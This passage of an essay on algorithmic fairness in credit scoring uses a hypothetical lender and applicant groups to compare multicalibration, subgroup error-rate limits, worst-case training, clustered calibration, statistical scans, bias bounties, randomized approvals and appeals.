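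Angelina Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers too often treat race, gender, age and disability as interchangeable. One test of language models took stereotypes, such as the claim that women should not work in science and engineering, and applied each to every group on its list. It therefore counted "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype of Asians is nearly the opposite. A generic measure can also entirely miss harms that affect only certain groups, such as software referring to a transgender person by the wrong gender.

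Wang sees uses for general methods. They can draw attention to neglected groups, such as disabled people, with little extra work, and a wage gap means much the same for any group. But she asks researchers to justify each transfer of a method from one group to another. She also thinks that context makes the number of groups manageable, because law and history show which ones matter for a given use. That works for groups with a history, but nobody would find H that way. Wang mentions a New York City rule that lets auditors of automated hiring tools leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. H makes up 1.6% of the lender's applicants, so a similar rule for lending would let an auditor leave it out even if somebody had named it.

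Philosophers disagree along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden defends calibration with a thought experiment about people assigned to two rooms, and assumes that fairness does not depend on the kind of group. Lazar and Stone instead hold in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. G is more like one of Hedden's rooms than like an oppressed minority, so ignoring history does less damage in its case. But a guarantee that suits G may be too weak for a group whose members face obstacles everywhere.

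The strongest challenge to equal treatment comes from cases where accurate scores seem to add to an injustice. Suppose the lender can tell from its data which applicants have recently fled an abusive partner. All 200 of them have a score of 0.75, but only 55% repay. The multicalibration procedure would lower their scores to 0.55, and the lender would start refusing them. Hellman's objection to compounding injustice applies directly, because the lender would be using the effects of abuse as a reason to make the victims worse off.

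Eidelson accepts only part of this objection. A company that treats abuse as one more financial variable may seem to regard it as acceptable, and it adds to the burden on people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. But if the lender counts every recent move against an applicant, whatever the reason, Eidelson would say that it is not exploiting the abuse and owes these women what it owes anyone else equally badly off and risky. Hellman would reply that it still holds the effects of a wrong against the victim. Multicalibration cannot distinguish the two views, because it requires only that the score match the repayment rate.

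Eidelson has a different reason for favouring some groups. He thinks anti-discrimination law helps people whose disadvantage is part of a visible social pattern because breaking the pattern benefits society as a whole. Others, including the people in G, would get no such help, though they may be just as badly off or have suffered an equally serious wrong. A lender could combine the two approaches by keeping its scores accurate for every group in C and, where the law allows it, using a lower threshold for groups with a history of exclusion. The abuse victims might then get their loans despite the lower score, but the 104 would still be refused.

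## Other ways to find and protect groups without naming them

Multicalibration doesn't limit how often a lender refuses people who would have repaid. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a limit for a very large number of groups at once. Other researchers have looked for neglected groups by training on the worst-predicted cases, by clustering, by statistical scans and by paying outsiders to search. A lender can also keep the same scores but change how it uses them.

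### Equal error rates in every subgroup

A lender commits fairness gerrymandering, on purpose or by accident, when its decisions look fair for each trait on a list but not for combinations of traits. For example, 1,000 applicants might divide evenly among the four combinations of two yes-or-no traits, and the lender might approve only those with both traits or neither.

| | Has trait B | Lacks trait B | Approved overall |
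|---|---|---|---|
| Has trait A | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| Lacks trait A | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Approved overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who checks one trait at a time finds a 50% approval rate for both values of each trait, although the lender always refuses two of the four combinations. If neither trait is related to repayment, the false refusal rates also look equal.

Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a type of rule, as in multicalibration, and limit the unfairness in every group that such a rule can describe. Applied to false refusals, their condition is

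(share of all applicants who are in the group and would repay) × | false-refusal rate in the group − overall false-refusal rate | ≤ tolerance

Suppose the lender refuses 10% of all applicants who would repay. It refuses all 104 good borrowers in the rest of G, so the left-hand side is 0.0104 × 0.90, or about 0.0094. To meet a tolerance of 0.005, the lender would have to approve about 42% of these borrowers. It can't tell them from the 136 defaulters in the rest of G, so it would approve about 44 good borrowers and 57 defaulters.

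To train a model that meets the condition, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs:

1. The learner picks the classifier (a rule that approves or refuses) with the fewest mistakes.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest violation and, if it exceeds the tolerance, sets a penalty for it.
3. The learner picks a new classifier that minimises mistakes plus the average of all penalties so far.
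4. The auditor examines a random mixture of all the learner's classifiers so far, and the game returns to step 2.

The result is the mixture itself, so two identical applicants may get different decisions. One version of the game provably comes close to the most accurate fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds if both programs search perfectly. No fast program can always search perfectly, because the auditor's task is as hard as the search in multicalibration.

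The researchers tested a simpler version, which has no guaranteed finishing time, on 1,994 American communities. The learner used 122 features to predict which communities had high crime, and the auditor could define groups using 18 of them, mostly about race. Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The models ranged from a 21% error rate with no detected unfairness to a 12% error rate with a violation of 0.025. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong 30% of the time. A violation of 0.025 is large enough to allow a gap of 50 percentage points in a group whose low-crime members make up 5% of all communities. The researchers measured these results on the training data.

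The method addresses the unequal error rates that multicalibration leaves, but it is less suited to unnamed groups. Adding groups to a multicalibrated model never forces the lender to ignore a real difference in risk, whereas requiring equal error rates for more and more groups eventually does. If the auditor could define groups using every fact the lender uses, and tolerated no difference in error rates, all good borrowers would need the same chance of approval, which the lender could achieve only by ignoring the data. Someone therefore has to decide which features the auditor may use. Kearns and colleagues restrict the auditor to protected attributes, which would rule out G.

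Two newer variants keep this restriction. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) replaces the auditor's approximate search with a solver that can prove it has found the most unfair combination in the data. Training starts without fairness constraints and adds one whenever the solver finds a group whose unfairness exceeds the limit. Fewer than ten constraints were often enough. The models are simple enough for people to read, but the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

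*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deals with combinations of traits that have too few members to measure. Its method drops the smallest combinations, adds back every group defined by a single trait, and trains one adversary, a program that tries to infer people's groups from their scores. The predictor learns to make this difficult. One adversary is enough for any number of groups, and the method beat its competitors on standard datasets, especially when many groups were tiny. But it aims for similar scores in all groups, so it would push the scores of H and the rest of G closer together even though 85% of H and 43% of the rest repay.

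### Training for the worst-off part of the data

A developer can also try to protect groups without describing them at all. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction missed, so a small group with large losses hardly affects the result. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, minimise the worst average loss that any sufficiently large part of the population could have. The developer supplies the training data and a guess at the smallest group's share of the population. The method then minimises

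C × √(average of the squared excess of each loss over η) + η

Losses below the cut-off η count as zero excess, so training focuses on the cases the model predicts worst. The method also chooses η, and the constant C grows as the smallest group shrinks. The researchers prove that no group of at least the assumed size can have an average loss above this quantity, whoever its members are.

They were mainly worried about a feedback loop. If a speech recogniser works badly for some people, they stop using it, so the next version has less data about them and works even worse. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training had usually become much less accurate for one group by about round 300, while worst-case training stayed at about 80% accuracy for both. They also had crowd workers copy tweets in African-American or Standard American English using autocomplete, then used the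 workers' answers to simulate what would happen over time. For the African-American English tweets, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The figures for the Standard American English tweets fell slightly. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying.

The method would probably do nothing for H, because a large loss often reflects bad luck. The average log loss in H is 0.57, while the 40 daytime applicants who defaulted despite an accurate score of 0.90 each have a log loss of 2.30. If η were 1, training would give no weight to anyone in G and would concentrate on those 40, even though the model made no avoidable error on them.

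Wrong labels cause the same problem. Suppose a model correctly gives a 0.70 chance of repaying to late payers whom the lender wrongly recorded as defaulters. Their losses would be 1.20, compared with 0.36 for recorded repayers with the same score, so the method would give the most weight to fitting the lender's mistake. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or malicious data can easily resemble a minority group, and they call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. It is better suited to services such as speech recognition, where a large loss usually means the service has failed someone.

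Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, reduce the influence of isolated bad cases by requiring some structure. They assume that the population is a mixture of a few hidden groups. One neural network uses sensitive attributes, such as sex, race and income, to estimate how strongly each person belongs to each group. A separate network for each group makes a prediction from the person's other data, and the final prediction is a weighted average. Training minimises

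(1 − α) × average loss + α × loss in the worst hidden group

An α between 0.05 and 0.1 worked well. On three real datasets with numerical outcomes, the method improved predictions for the worst-served group and stayed competitive overall. The researchers checked this on combinations of attributes that they had not given the method as groups.

A few hidden groups are unlikely to include one as specific as H. The standard version looks for these groups only in sensitive attributes, while a second version uses all the features. Both versions raise a legal question, because the weights can lead to different predictions for two applicants who differ only in ethnicity.

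### Groups inside the model

A developer can look for groups by checking which people a trained model treats as similar. *Clustered Calibration* describes a way to do this with a trained model and some records not used to train it. For a model made of many decision trees, the method records where each person ends up in every tree, then sorts people with similar paths into clusters, four by default. It fits one recalibration curve for everyone and one for each cluster. A penalty keeps the cluster curves close to the general one, which limits how closely a small cluster's curve can fit chance patterns. Each person's final score is a weighted average of the cluster curves' outputs, with more weight on the clusters that the person most resembles.

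Across six datasets about people, covering topics such as income, credit and hospital stays, the average log loss was 0.376 without recalibration, 0.2998 with one ordinary curve (Platt scaling) and 0.2983 with clusters. Almost all of the gain came from ordinary recalibration. The best clustered version beat the best ordinary one in all 36 comparisons, by a median of 0.24%, but it was chosen from nine versions and the ordinary one from only three.

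Small average gains could hide a large gain for a small group, but the method gives no guarantee for any group. It is also likely to miss H, because the lender's original model gave almost no weight to utility bills, so H and the rest of G look nearly the same inside it. Clustering the raw data would avoid this dependence on the model and worked almost as well in the experiments, but with four clusters H would still share a curve with many other people. Meta's MCGrad searches directly for errors, so it does not depend on which people look similar inside the original model.

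### Scanning for a group with wrong scores

A regulator might first want to know whether there is any group with badly wrong scores. Feng and colleagues devised a statistical test for this in 2023, and Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, applied it to skin-cancer detection. The test needs the model's scores, the true outcomes and some facts about each patient:

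1. Train several models on part of the records to predict how far each score is from the truth.
2. In the other records, select the patients whose scores are supposedly too low. Multiply each one's predicted error by the actual error and add up the results.
3. Simulate outcomes as if all the scores were right, and count how often chance produces a total as large as the real one.
4. Shuffle one feature at a time and see how much the total falls. A large fall suggests that the feature helps to define the group.

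A second test checks for scores that are too high. Dominique and colleagues examined the winning entry from a 2020 competition with 3,308 teams. The entry combines 90 sets of model weights, and they also examined two of its component models. They used 10,982 images from six skin clinics and another 603 from a New York hospital.

All 12 tests found miscalibration. In 11 of them, age mattered more than any feature except the model's own score. On the larger dataset, the winning model mostly overestimated risk. An ordinary comparison of how well it ranked men and women in two age bands had found no significant differences on that dataset. The researchers set the tolerance to zero, however, so the tests could reject a model over errors too small to matter to a patient. Skin tone did not stand out, but this is weak evidence that the scores were right for patients with darker skin, because each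 test pointed to only one group and the smaller dataset had very few such patients.

This test could find H if one of the models in step 1 learned that people with long records of paid bills tend to get scores that are too low. It would also give the regulator a measure of how surprising the error was, which a plain search would not. However, it doesn't correct the error, and a negative result shows only that those models found no pattern.

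### Paying outsiders to search

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) adapts this idea to prediction. A participant submits a rule that defines a group and a model that predicts better for that group than the existing model does. A program checks whether the submitted model is better and, if it is, adds the improvement to the existing model.

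Suppose a debt charity submits H with the prediction that everyone in it will repay. The lender's refusals are wrong for 136 of the 160 people, and the charity's prediction is wrong for 24. If the lender adopts the prediction, its error rate in H falls from 85% to 15%, and its overall error rate falls by 1.12 percentage points. If the lender accepted only submissions that lowered overall error by at least one point, it could accept at most 100, so the process would have to end.

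The framework guarantees that accepting an improvement does not force a trade-off between groups or with overall accuracy. The process ends with either the best possible model or one that the participants can no longer improve, which may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. Nobody could win a bounty for the rest of G either, because most of the 240 would default and approving them all would increase errors.

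Bounties partly address the complaint that a lender does not care enough to look for its mistakes, because people with a reason to care can look instead. They require data with outcomes, which may expose applicants' private information, and a lender willing to act on what it learns. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports criticism that companies running their own programmes have a conflict of interest and little incentive to use the results. One proposal is for affected communities to own the programmes. The overview also mentions paying for useful reports that have no immediate fix, which would let the charity report a group before it had a better model for that group.

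### Changing the decision

The 104 will get loans only if the lender accepts more risk or obtains more information. The table shows what different measures could do for the 240 people in the rest of G, assuming as before that one default costs as much as the lender earns on about 2.3 repaid loans.

| Measure | Good borrowers approved (of 104) | Defaulters approved (of 136) | Effect on profit, counted in repaid loans |
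|---|---|---|---|
| Random approval of one in ten | 10 | 14 | −21 |
| Error-rate limit with a tolerance of 0.005 | 44 | 57 | −89 |
| Fewer inputs, if this leads to approval of everyone | 104 | 136 | −213 |
| Appeal with an informative document | 83 | 27 | +20, minus the cost of reviews |

Another approach is to randomise some refusals. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that when there is not enough for everyone with a claim, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose by giving them a chance. The argument fits jobs and transplant organs better than loans, because a lender can usually make another loan if it expects to be repaid. But a lottery would still make it less likely that every lender refuses the same person. If five lenders share the same accurate score and each approves at random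 one in ten of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, a member of the 104 has a 41% chance of getting at least one loan, rather than no chance. The lenders must draw independently, because in a shared lottery anyone refused by one lender would be refused by all five.

Always choosing the same people also prevents decision-makers from learning, according to the same work, and this is a stronger argument for randomizing loans. If the original lender had approved one in ten of G at random, it would have lent to about 16 people in H, and about 14 would have repaid. If each had a 60% chance of repaying, 14 or more would repay only about 2% of the time. This is useful evidence for someone who already suspects an error in H, but a search through millions of groups would find many equally striking results by chance. The lender would need several years of random approvals, and each year would cost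 it the profit on about 13 repaid loans.

*Rewarding exploration.* The bonus that reduced sorting in the hiring game depended on a list of groups. A lender could instead pay its staff, or program its model, to favour applicants unlike anyone whose repayment it has observed. The first loan to someone who applies at night, on an old phone, after a recent move would earn a large bonus, and later loans to similar applicants would earn less. This would concentrate the experiments where the lender has the fewest records, whereas a lottery spreads them over everyone below the threshold. Somebody would still have to decide which applicants count as similar, and a lender that had never recorded utility bills could not explore H separately.

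*Limiting inputs.* If a regulator banned the use of phones and application times, the lender could no longer single out G. People would not have to plan around those facts, and the lender could not use them to demean anyone. Whether the 240 got loans would depend on whom the lender grouped them with instead. Suppose it scores them with 1,000 other recent movers. If 80% of the others repay, the combined rate is 73% and everyone gets a loan, but if 75% repay, it is 69% and the lender refuses all 1,240. H would probably join other recent movers with long records of paid bills and keep its loans, but a ban that also covered utility bills would remove the evidence in H's favour.

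*Reasons and appeals.* A refused applicant who learns why can correct a mistake or supply information the lender never asked for. Suppose 80% of the good borrowers in the rest of G could get a letter from an employer, but only 20% of the defaulters could. If all 240 appealed, about 110 would have the letter, and 75% of those would repay, so the lender would want to approve them. Before the cost of the 240 reviews, it would gain the profit on about 20 loans. Appeals would therefore be profitable only if each review cost less than about a twelfth of the profit on a loan. The 21 good borrowers without a letter would still get nothing, as would anyone who didn't know how to appeal or lacked the time.

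Appeals also depend on accurate reasons. Programs that explain a complex model's decisions usually estimate afterwards which features mattered most. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and concluded that such explanations cannot be used to certify that a model is fair. Developers can manipulate them to hide discrimination, and other researchers have found them less reliable for minorities. An applicant who is told that her phone was the problem, when her recent move counted more, may buy a new phone and not submit the employer's letter. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter supports would help, because the lender would have to justify its use of the move as well as disclose it.
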